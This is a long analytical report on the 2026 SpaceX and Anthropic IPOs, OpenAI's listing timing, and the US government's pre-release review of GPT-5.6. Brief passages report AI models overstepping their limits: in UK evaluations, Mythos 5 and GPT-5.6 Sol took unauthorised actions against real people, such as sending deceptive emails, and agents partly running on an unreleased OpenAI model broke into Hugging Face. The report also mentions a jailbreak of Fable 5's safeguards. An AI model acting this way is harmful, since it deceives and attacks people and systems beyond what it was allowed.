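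A greenshoe lets the banks sell more shares than the main offering contains, usually 15% more. If the share price rises, the banks buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price, and the company raises more money. If the price falls, they buy the shares on the market instead, which supports the price but raises no money for the company. SpaceX's shares rose, so it got the extra money. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives a final total of 638.9 million shares. At $135 each, they would come to $86.25 billion, slightly more than the $85.7 billion in the same announcement, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out some of the banks' discount.

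Anthropic originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors ordered several times the number on offer, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), and on 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83. That raised about $81 billion, a third more than the original plan would have raised at the middle of its price range. Trading began on 19 November.

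Anthropic (2026) then announced that its banks had bought another 147 million shares, also at $83. It had privately sold $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) and many others used a figure of $107.3 billion, which includes the main offering and this private sale but not the banks' extra shares.

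| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Main offering | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Including the banks' extra shares | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Private sale at the same time | none announced | $26.0 billion |
| Total | $85.7 billion | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of Anthropic's total went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the company received the rest, before fees. The usually quoted valuation of $1.5 trillion includes shares that staff may receive later through options and similar awards. The shares that already existed were worth about $1.1 trillion, so the public bought roughly 8% of them, compared with just under 5% at SpaceX.

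### How the shares have traded

SpaceX shares opened at $150, rose to $226 within days and were back at about $162 by early July, according to Fortune (2026). On 31 July they closed at $108.37, and Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) called the listing "a cautionary tale" for Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors were worried about SpaceX's losses and its planned spending on AI. The company then had a profitable third quarter, and its shares closed at $132.01 on 4 December, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026). At that price, investors who had held their shares since the IPO were down about 2%, while those who had bought at the peak were down about 42%.

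The small float may have made these swings larger. The IPO researcher Jay Ritter suggested in The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier* that when few shares are available, a fairly small change in demand can move the price a lot. If that happened here, the first weeks of trading are a poor guide to how much money investors have for AI companies.

Anthropic's shares closed 17% up on their first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. They then slumped, but later recovered. Pejic credits the recovery partly to MSCI adding Anthropic to an index of large companies, which obliged some funds to buy the shares.

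### Where the money for a large IPO comes from

Most share funds keep little spare cash, so they pay for new shares by selling old ones, which can raise a lot of money. According to Bloomberg data cited by Quartz (2026), actively managed funds that measure themselves against the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, hold $3.4 trillion. If those funds alone had bought all the shares that SpaceX and Anthropic sold to the public, they would have had to move about 5% of their money. A $60 billion OpenAI listing would raise that to 7%. Other investors also bought many of the shares, so the amount these funds actually had to move was smaller.

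A fund's own limits may stop it from buying OpenAI shares long before it runs out of other investments to sell. For example, a hypothetical $100 billion fund might cap its holdings in companies that develop leading AI models at 3% of its money. If it bought $1 billion of SpaceX and $1.5 billion of Anthropic at their IPO prices, it would have room for about $500 million of OpenAI. By 4 December, its Anthropic shares would be worth about $2.2 billion, which would put the fund slightly over its cap. It could then buy OpenAI shares only by selling some of its SpaceX or Anthropic shares.

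A successful first listing can make investors keener on AI but leave funds that limit their AI holdings with less room to buy shares in the next company. Those funds would probably sell Anthropic shares to buy OpenAI only if they thought OpenAI was the better investment at its price.

### Index funds

An index fund has to own the companies in its index. The providers of some of the main US indexes changed their rules in 2026 to let very large, newly listed companies join sooner.

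| Index | When a very large new company can join |
|---|---|
| Russell US indexes | After the fifth trading day |
| Nasdaq-100 | After the fifteenth trading day |
| S&P 500 | After at least 12 months, if profitable |

FTSE Russell (2026) announced its faster entry rule on 26 May. Nasdaq (2026) has applied a similar rule since 1 May to companies that would rank among the 40 largest in the Nasdaq-100. Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be available to trade. It now limits the weight of a company with few tradable shares to three times the value of those shares.

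Nasdaq gives an example that happens to resemble a possible OpenAI listing. A company valued at $1 trillion floats 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. It counts in the index as if it were worth $180 billion, or about 1% of the index's total value. If funds that follow the index have $600 billion, they have to buy about $6 billion of the new shares, a tenth of the float.

The funds pay for this by selling a little of everything else they hold. If SpaceX made up 2% of the index, they would sell about $120 million of SpaceX shares to buy OpenAI. They would do the same however many AI companies had joined the index earlier, so joining first gives a company almost no advantage in attracting this part of the demand.

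Compulsory buying by index funds gave SpaceX's share price little protection. It fell by about a third in July, even though the company joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. Other traders know that the funds have to buy and can buy before them. *The Disappearing Index Effect*, by Greenwood and Sammon, found that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by an average of 7.4% in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the 2010s.

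The largest pool of index money, about $7.5 trillion in funds that directly follow the S&P 500, is also the hardest for OpenAI to reach. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected proposals to relax the index's entry rules for very large companies. To join, a company still needs 12 months of trading, a float of at least 10%, and a profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026) reported that the investment bank Evercore ISI did not expect SpaceX to make an annual profit until 2027. OpenAI has much larger losses relative to its sales and could wait far longer. S&P Dow Jones Indices eased its rules for broader indexes that cover nearly the whole US market, so funds that follow those could buy OpenAI soon after a listing.

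### When insiders can sell

A lock-up is an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a set period after an IPO, traditionally 180 days. SpaceX split its lock-up into stages. On 6 August, ordinary employees and some early investors became free to sell 911.5 million shares, more than were sold in the IPO. The share price rose that day, after falling about 14% the day before in response to SpaceX's first results as a listed company. Fortune (2026) suggested that there was no rush to sell because SpaceX's employees had been able to sell shares for years before the IPO. OpenAI's staff have had similar opportunities through tender offers.

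Viraj Patel of the research firm Vanda told CNN that small investors had bought more SpaceX shares than they sold on every day since the listing. Investors who expected employees to sell may also have sold their own shares before 6 August, which would have made a fall that day less likely.

About 1.3 billion more shares became eligible for sale in October, two trading days after the third-quarter results, and this time the price fell by about 9%. Carter reports that around 197 million shares were traded that day, so insiders can have sold at most 15% of the newly eligible shares. Up to 797.6 million more become eligible on 8 December. At the 4 December price, they are worth about $105 billion, more than SpaceX raised in its IPO.

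It is hard to tell what caused each of these falls and rises because the releases come so close to quarterly results. Field and Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) and found an average fall of 1.5% over the three days around the end of a lock-up, after adjusting for the wider market. That is a small fall, considering that everybody knows the date in advance. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher.

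Insiders' sales also take less money out of the stock market than an IPO of the same size. These companies spend what they raise, mostly on chips and data centres, whereas an employee who sells $1 million of SpaceX shares may put much of the money into other shares, possibly including OpenAI's.

### How one listing can help the next

A successful IPO can also make the next one easier. Before Anthropic listed, no company that mainly develops frontier AI models had sold shares to the general public, so investors had no market price to compare OpenAI with. They now have Anthropic's audited accounts, its daily share price and a long list of risks that lawyers have worked through. Dina (2026) argued in *SpaceX IPO*, the day before SpaceX began trading, that the company's performance would set the benchmark for Anthropic and OpenAI.

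In November, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price, even though AI shares had been weak for weeks and Jensen Huang had suddenly resigned as head of Nvidia. Investors could have used SpaceX as a benchmark and concluded from its fall in July that AI companies were overpriced, but Anthropic's sale suggests they did not.

SpaceX's record IPO did not prevent Anthropic from holding a bigger one five months later, which is evidence against the view that one such sale uses up the available money. Anthropic might have raised even more if SpaceX had never listed, but there is no way to know. SpaceX's share price was also about 20% higher in early December than on 6 August, even though investors had just put $93.5 billion into Anthropic. SpaceX's improved results probably explain much of the rise.

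### What research on earlier IPOs found

The best evidence for the claim that the three companies compete for the same investors' money comes from *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009), a study of 254 IPOs in emerging markets. If investors sell similar shares to buy a new one, the shares that usually move in step with the new company should fall relative to other shares. The study found that they did in the month of the IPO, and that the effect was stronger for large IPOs and in markets less open to foreign money.

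The US market is almost fully open to foreign money, so the effect should be weaker there. But no company in the study sold close to $90 billion of shares, and SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI are close substitutes for investors who want to own AI companies. An OpenAI IPO would probably lower Anthropic's share price a little, and Anthropic's IPO may have lowered what investors would pay for OpenAI.

*The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that listed US companies' shares fell when a competitor completed an IPO and rose when one withdrew its IPO. The companies' profits also got worse after a competitor listed, which suggests that the competitor was using money from the IPO to take their customers, as well as drawing away investors. Anthropic received about $118 billion in November, before fees, and can spend it on computing to compete with ChatGPT. That would make OpenAI worth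 less even if investors had unlimited cash.

An earlier study, *Does an Industry Effect Exist for Initial Public Offerings?* (Akhigbe, Borde and Whyte, 2003), examined 2,493 US IPOs from 1989 to 2000. It found no significant average effect on competitors' share prices because helpful and harmful effects roughly cancelled out. Competitors gained when an IPO was the first for a long time in a quiet industry, probably because investors learned something new from it. They lost when a large company listed in a highly competitive industry. AI in 2026 looks much more like the second case, although Anthropic did give investors a lot of new information.

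*IPO Market Cycles* (Lowry and Schwert, 2002) found that more US companies filed to go public after periods when new listings had high first-day returns. Lowry and Schwert attributed this mainly to what companies and banks learn about investor demand during an offering. Other companies can use the same information for free.

None of these four studies measured how much a private company could raise just after its closest rival had listed, which is OpenAI's situation, and they look at effects over days or months. The consultancy Capital Economics warned in June that share sales had surged towards the end of the last three major stock market booms and that the AI boom might have months left, interactive investor reported. Three booms are a very small sample. Companies also prefer to sell shares when prices are high, so a surge of IPOs can come before a crash without causing it.

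### Was money short, or was OpenAI less attractive?

OpenAI's private round is the closest thing to a test, because OpenAI was seeking money in the same weeks as Anthropic. It had cut both its valuation and the size of the round by 30 October, almost three weeks before investors had to pay for their shares in Anthropic's IPO. The round was still unfinished on 1 December. The cuts came too early to have been caused by investors having already spent their money on the IPO, but investors knew it was coming and may have held money back for it.

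Anthropic's large order book is weaker evidence of plentiful money than it seems, because investors in a popular IPO often order more than they want, expecting to get only part of it. Suppose they ordered three times the original 825 million shares, or about $205 billion at the final price. (AsiaOne reported only "several times".) Anthropic and its selling shareholders took $93.5 billion, which left more than $110 billion of orders unfilled. But if half of all the orders were for shares investors didn't actually want, only about $9 billion of real demand was left, less than OpenAI wanted.

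Many of those investors could not have bought OpenAI's shares in a private round. Such rounds are open mainly to institutions and rich people, and mutual funds can keep only a limited part of their money in shares that are hard to sell. OpenAI could reach far more buyers by listing, so a slow private round does not show that an IPO would fail.

The clearest overlap is among large technology companies. Microsoft and Nvidia both own shares in OpenAI, and both were among the seven companies that put $26 billion into Anthropic's private sale in November. Anthropic did not announce how much each company paid, but the sale was bigger than the round OpenAI was struggling to complete. These companies had money to invest in an AI company and put it into Anthropic, though some of them sell it chips or computing, which gives them a reason to invest that has little to do with the price.

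Investors may also have turned OpenAI down because Anthropic was a better alternative, even if they still had money to invest. Pejic holds this view, and it fits investors' reported complaints about OpenAI's valuation and need for cash. If so, listing before Anthropic would have helped OpenAI only until Anthropic published its accounts. Investors would then have compared the two companies, and OpenAI's share price would have fallen if Anthropic looked better.

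Several kinds of evidence could separate a shortage of money from a lack of interest in OpenAI:

- **Other fundraising.** If money was short, other AI companies should also have had trouble selling shares in October and November. If only OpenAI did, the problem was probably OpenAI or its price.
- **The response to a lower price.** Orders should rise quickly after a price cut if investors have money but think the shares are too expensive. OpenAI cut its target by about 11% in October and still had trouble, so either money was short or $1.25 trillion was still too high.
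- **What happens after Anthropic's IPO.** Investors who got fewer Anthropic shares than they wanted had cash to spare from 20 November. OpenAI's round should have filled up soon afterwards if they had only been waiting, but by 1 December it had not. Eleven days is a short time for a private deal.
- **What funds sold.** Large US investment managers have to report their listed shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The reports for December, due by mid-February 2027, will show whether Anthropic's buyers sold SpaceX, Nvidia and other AI shares to pay for it.

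So far the evidence suggests that OpenAI's price is a bigger obstacle than a lack of investors' money. Anthropic raised its own price in a weak market, and investors objected to OpenAI's valuation before Anthropic had sold any shares to the public. The companies still compete to a lesser degree, because funds that limit their AI holdings now have less room, and OpenAI will have to persuade some of them to sell shares in a rival.

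### Listing first or waiting

In June, OpenAI could still have tried to list before Anthropic. For a few months, investors who wanted shares in a big AI model developer could have bought only OpenAI's on the stock market. It could have raised money before funds reached their limits, and with less risk of the boom ending first. It would also have had the cash to buy computing power while Anthropic was still private, which Hsu, Reed and Rocholl's results suggest is the most important advantage.

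The argument for waiting was that OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's listing. Such lessons are more useful to a company whose value is hard to judge. But OpenAI had much larger losses than Anthropic, and an unflattering comparison would reduce the benefit of waiting.

OpenAI can no longer list first, but it still has to choose a date, and other companies' shares will come to market throughout 2027. If Anthropic's insiders have a traditional 180-day lock-up, it will end in mid-May. Around 60% of SpaceX's shares, including Musk's, stay locked until the middle of the year. Musk has about 6.4 billion shares, worth roughly $845 billion in early December, and can sell them all at once after 366 days. He is unlikely to sell many, because they give him control of the company. But some of the other owners will sell, and investors may want to keep cash ready in case the price drops. OpenAI would avoid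 most of this selling by listing before May, as long as its audited 2026 accounts and the SEC's review of them are finished in time.

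## The government's review of GPT-5.6 and what it means for a share sale

OpenAI does not fully control when it can sell a new model, which complicates any plan for a listing. In June 2026, US officials asked it to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6 from nearly all its customers. OpenAI's chief scientist had told staff that the model might come out that month, but the company agreed to the request and did not release it to everybody until 9 July.

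### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models are above it.

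The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

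The order places the 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before its general release. A company that allowed the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners would keep the model from most customers for about six weeks.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for releasing AI models. But it does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws, and ten days later they used one of those powers.

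### How Anthropic's models went offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. This directive required Anthropic to block every foreign national from using the models, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

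CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It presumably could not tell quickly which users were foreign. A company that already had controls to establish users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that AI companies consider whether they need such controls.

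The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a lot to lose, and so had a reason to play down the problem. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, so cooperating with officials beforehand had not protected it.

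The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. On 1 July, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, carried a statement in which Anthropic traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. Fable 5 would return gradually, and Mythos 5 would go to US organisations first.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI started showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before its launch, and Altman held meetings with the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science and technology policy, then asked the company to limit the release, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

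Altman told staff about the limited release at a question-and-answer session on 24 June. The same day he discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In a memo the next day, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

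The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. It covered three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described the process more mildly in public. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company told Fortune that it sent names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). Feedback could mean a veto or just a comment. Altman's memo is probably the better guide, because he was telling employees what to expect from customers' requests, though he also had some reason to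 present the delay as somebody else's decision.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI announced the launch late that night and released all three versions two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and called their technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

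### The security case and OpenAI's objection

The officials were worried about hacking. A model that finds flaws in software can help people fix them, but it can also help criminals and foreign spies break in. Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because the government had started to treat AI companies more harshly in general.

OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with an earlier preview version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI also reported that Sol had not reached the "critical" level in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such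 thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

A short preview lets selected defenders start fixing flaws before attackers get the same model, and shows how the safeguards work with real customers. OpenAI accepted such a preview but wrote that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and "cyber defenders". A hospital that was not among the 20 companies could not use Sol to check its own systems. This objection is weak when the delay is 13 days but stronger when it is several months. A longer delay would also give capable Chinese models, which US officials can't hold back, time to catch up.

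Tests in July gave some support to the officials' caution. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, such as sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Sol was responsible for two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same version. The models also chose the targets themselves, which was a different problem from the one that worried Washington in June.

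### A request, a licence or an order?

The government made a request about GPT-5.6, and a company can refuse a request without breaking the law. Anthropic received a binding order, which tells a particular company to do something or stop doing it, and disobeying is illegal. Neither is a licensing system, under which a company needs permission before it can sell and the law usually sets out how to apply and appeal.

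| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Request to limit the release | Export-control directive |
| When it came | Before general release | After release |
| Could the company legally refuse? | Apparently yes | No |
| Effect on customers | All but about 20 companies had to wait | All customers lost access |
| How long it lasted | 13 days | Less than three weeks, then a gradual return |

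After reports that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official cited the 2 June order. The statement is right about the law, but hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for agencies to have approved the model, or with Altman's memo.

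Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to build "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" regime without consistent rules. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and the other would have little legal recourse.

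OpenAI had good reason to agree. It had just seen officials force Anthropic's best models off the market, and they could presumably have used the same power against GPT-5.6. But fear of a similar directive can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI also described the preview as the "strongest path to broader availability", and the general release came around when Altman had hoped. For 13 days, the government's request worked much like a licensing requirement, although it was legally only a request.

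Anthropic's objection differed from OpenAI's. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. Such a process might also suit investors better than voluntary reviews. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States without approval, yet many are listed, partly because the regulator publishes its criteria and sets target dates for its decisions, so investors can estimate the odds of approval. They couldn't do that for GPT-5.6 because the rules didn't exist yet.

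### Did the review delay the listing?

At the staff session of 24 June, Altman also said that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The article attributes the possible delay to a weak market, OpenAI's spending and the demands of public reporting. It does not claim that the government vetting and the possible delay are causally linked, although its headline mentions both.

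The dates don't suggest that the review was the cause either. Friar had favoured 2027 since at least the year before, long before anyone asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The review ended on 9 July, months before the autumn listing that reporters had expected, so OpenAI could have returned to the earlier date that summer if the review had been the main obstacle. In August, Friar was still telling staff to expect 2027.

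SoftBank's fall on 26 June can't settle the question, because reports of the limited release and the possible IPO delay had both come out the day before.

A weaker, indirect link is plausible. If OpenAI had prepared a public prospectus that summer, its lawyers would have had to describe a review system that officials were still designing. One reason Altman gave in September for not listing in 2026 was the need to work out how the industry and governments could cooperate. That connects the listing to relations between AI companies and governments, though not to GPT-5.6 in particular.

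### What a delayed model could cost shareholders

The review probably cost OpenAI some sales. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, and GPT-5.6 was on general sale for 84 days of the third. If the model brought in all of the increase, it earned about $39 million a day, and the 13-day delay cost roughly $510 million. The real figure could be much lower, because price cuts and other products also raised sales, or higher, if sales of the model were still climbing at the end of the quarter.

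Even if all $510 million had been profit, it would have been only 0.05% of a $1 trillion valuation, so a single delay of this length should matter little to long-term investors.

A longer delay could still cause trouble for a listed company. At the same daily rate, 30 more days would have taken about $1.2 billion, or 12%, off third-quarter revenue. If OpenAI had publicly forecast $10 billion, it would have missed that forecast badly because of a government decision. As a private company, it would have had to explain the shortfall to only a small number of investors.

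The damage to OpenAI would be greater if officials held back only its model than if every leading US developer faced the same wait, because business customers might sign long contracts with a competitor and not come back when the review ended. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, warns that a 30-day review could also delay new capabilities needed by companies that rely on frontier models.

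A review also creates a risk of insider trading. Altman told his staff about the limited release on 24 June, and the public learned of it from a leak the next day. If OpenAI had been listed, an employee who sold shares in between could have broken insider trading law. Officials and preview customers might also learn of a delay before investors do. The prospectus could not state the threshold for a covered model, because the threshold is classified and SEC Rule 171 keeps classified information out of registration statements. OpenAI could warn buyers that a review might delay its next model, but it might not be able to tell them how far above the threshold the model was.

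The worst time for an intervention would be during the share sale. The directive to Anthropic came 11 days after the company announced its confidential draft filing, and Fortune (2026) wrote the next day that the directive could make investors less enthusiastic about the IPO. But Anthropic had months to get its models back before it had to price its shares. If the directive had arrived during the roadshow, the company would probably have had to postpone the sale.

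### How Anthropic described the risk

Anthropic's prospectus shows what OpenAI might have to tell buyers. In a version that Reuters saw in early October, Anthropic said the Commerce Department's restrictions had led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and warned that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" with customers, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

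The filing also covered Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that these events could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions". Nolan reported that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. She also listed possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

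Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. OpenAI had no comparable public fight with the administration, so it could probably use milder language with investors. But it could not say that good relations were enough to avoid delays, because it had cooperated for weeks and still had to limit its launch.

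Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, especially if they sell to governments. Anthropic's warning deserves more attention than most because it described something that had already happened.

Investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares in the public offering even though they could read the warning, which suggests the risk of government intervention does not by itself prevent a very large listing. But both models were back on sale by then, so the IPO did not show what investors would pay for a company whose best product was offline.

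### The review system by December 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it did not publish the document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that observers had expected to see the unclassified parts, since the order classified only the tests and the threshold. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

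The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. Most public details about it come from unnamed sources. It reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. A group of officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review.

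The framework would also reportedly limit employees' access to their company's model during the review. This would affect a company that uses each model to help build the next. In the earlier hypothetical example of self-improvement, the fourth generation would take about three weeks, less time than a full review. But limiting staff access would address a risk that a check before public release misses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly running on a model OpenAI had not released.

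People with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, described the framework as a "de facto licensing regime" made in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies have read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition from left and right was calling for publication, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

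This secrecy may help OpenAI compete, since it knows rules that smaller developers don't. But people buying its shares would not know the rules either, so they could not check whether the next model was likely to need a review.

At the end of September, OpenAI and five other companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The White House published the plan's first deadlines on 3 December. The companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent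 board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 with newer models. The disappointing launch of one of them, GPT-6.2, seems to have hurt the company's revenue more visibly than the government's review of GPT-5.6 did.

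The new audits could still affect a listing in the first half of 2027. An auditor hired in December might be partway through its work when OpenAI publishes its prospectus. A favorable report would give investors some independent evidence about safety, but a serious problem found during the roadshow could delay the sale.

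## The reasons given for moving the listing to 2027

OpenAI's leaders gave different reasons in 2026 for waiting until 2027, and most of what they said became public through leaks. Of the statements in the table below, only Altman's September interview and Brockman's November remarks were on the record.

| Date | Statement or report | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Friar is aiming for 2027 | Reuters, citing unnamed sources |
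| January 2026 | OpenAI is aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026 | The Wall Street Journal |
| 8 June | Altman expects to list "within the next year" | A staff message leaked to The Information |
| 24–25 June | OpenAI is leaning towards 2027 | Reports of a staff session, then The New York Times |
| 19 August | Friar says 2027, or sooner if growth holds | Two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC |
| 11 September | Altman says "not 2026" | An interview with Fortune |
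| 4 November | Brockman expects OpenAI to be ready in 2027 | A public conference |
| 1 December | OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027 | EconoTimes, which names no source |

Friar made her August comment at a private staff meeting, so it did not put the date "on the record", as Dina wrote. Estrada more accurately called Altman's interview the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. The most specific date, the first half of 2027, has the weakest source, although it fits what Brockman said in November.

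### Friar and Altman disagree

Friar wanted to delay the listing months before the market turned in June. By January, when the Journal reported the fourth-quarter target, OpenAI had begun informal talks with banks and hired finance executives to prepare, according to Fortune (2026). But Friar told colleagues early in the year that the company would not be ready to list in 2026, The Information reported in April.

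Friar had two main reasons. One was the "procedural and organizational work" that a listing requires, a phrase from The Information that Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, quoted in his newsletter. The other was the risk from OpenAI's spending commitments. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), she doubted that slowing revenue growth could support Altman's plans for about $600 billion of servers. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* reported that she and other executives were tightening cost controls and financial oversight.

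A prospectus would have made both problems more serious, because OpenAI would have had to describe its commitments precisely and been liable for mistakes. According to PitchBook, OpenAI described roughly $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments in autumn 2025, but by February it was describing about $600 billion of computing through 2030.

PitchBook reports that Altman was planning an earlier debut, in September, at a $1 trillion valuation, even though he had said in December that he was "0%" excited to run a public company. His lack of enthusiasm is therefore a poor explanation for the delay.

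The dispute may have been part of a wider problem between them. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI had excluded Friar from key discussions about infrastructure and capital, and Zitron noted that she had not reported to Altman since August 2025, though finance chiefs usually report to the chief executive. But the reporting line changed two months before Reuters first described her preference for 2027, so the change may have had nothing to do with the listing.

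In late April, Altman and Friar jointly called a Journal report about their differences "ridiculous". They said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Their denial was about computing power, so they may still have disagreed about when to list. The evidence that they did comes from unnamed sources, but three newsrooms reported parts of it over six months, so it is probably broadly correct.

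### The June report and the fall in SoftBank's shares

By 24 June Altman was telling staff that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027. According to Techzine, the Times reported the same the next day, citing three people familiar with the discussions. Altman had come round to Friar's date, but apparently for a different reason. His advisers had told him that a 2026 listing would mean accepting a valuation below $1 trillion, which he called a "non-starter".

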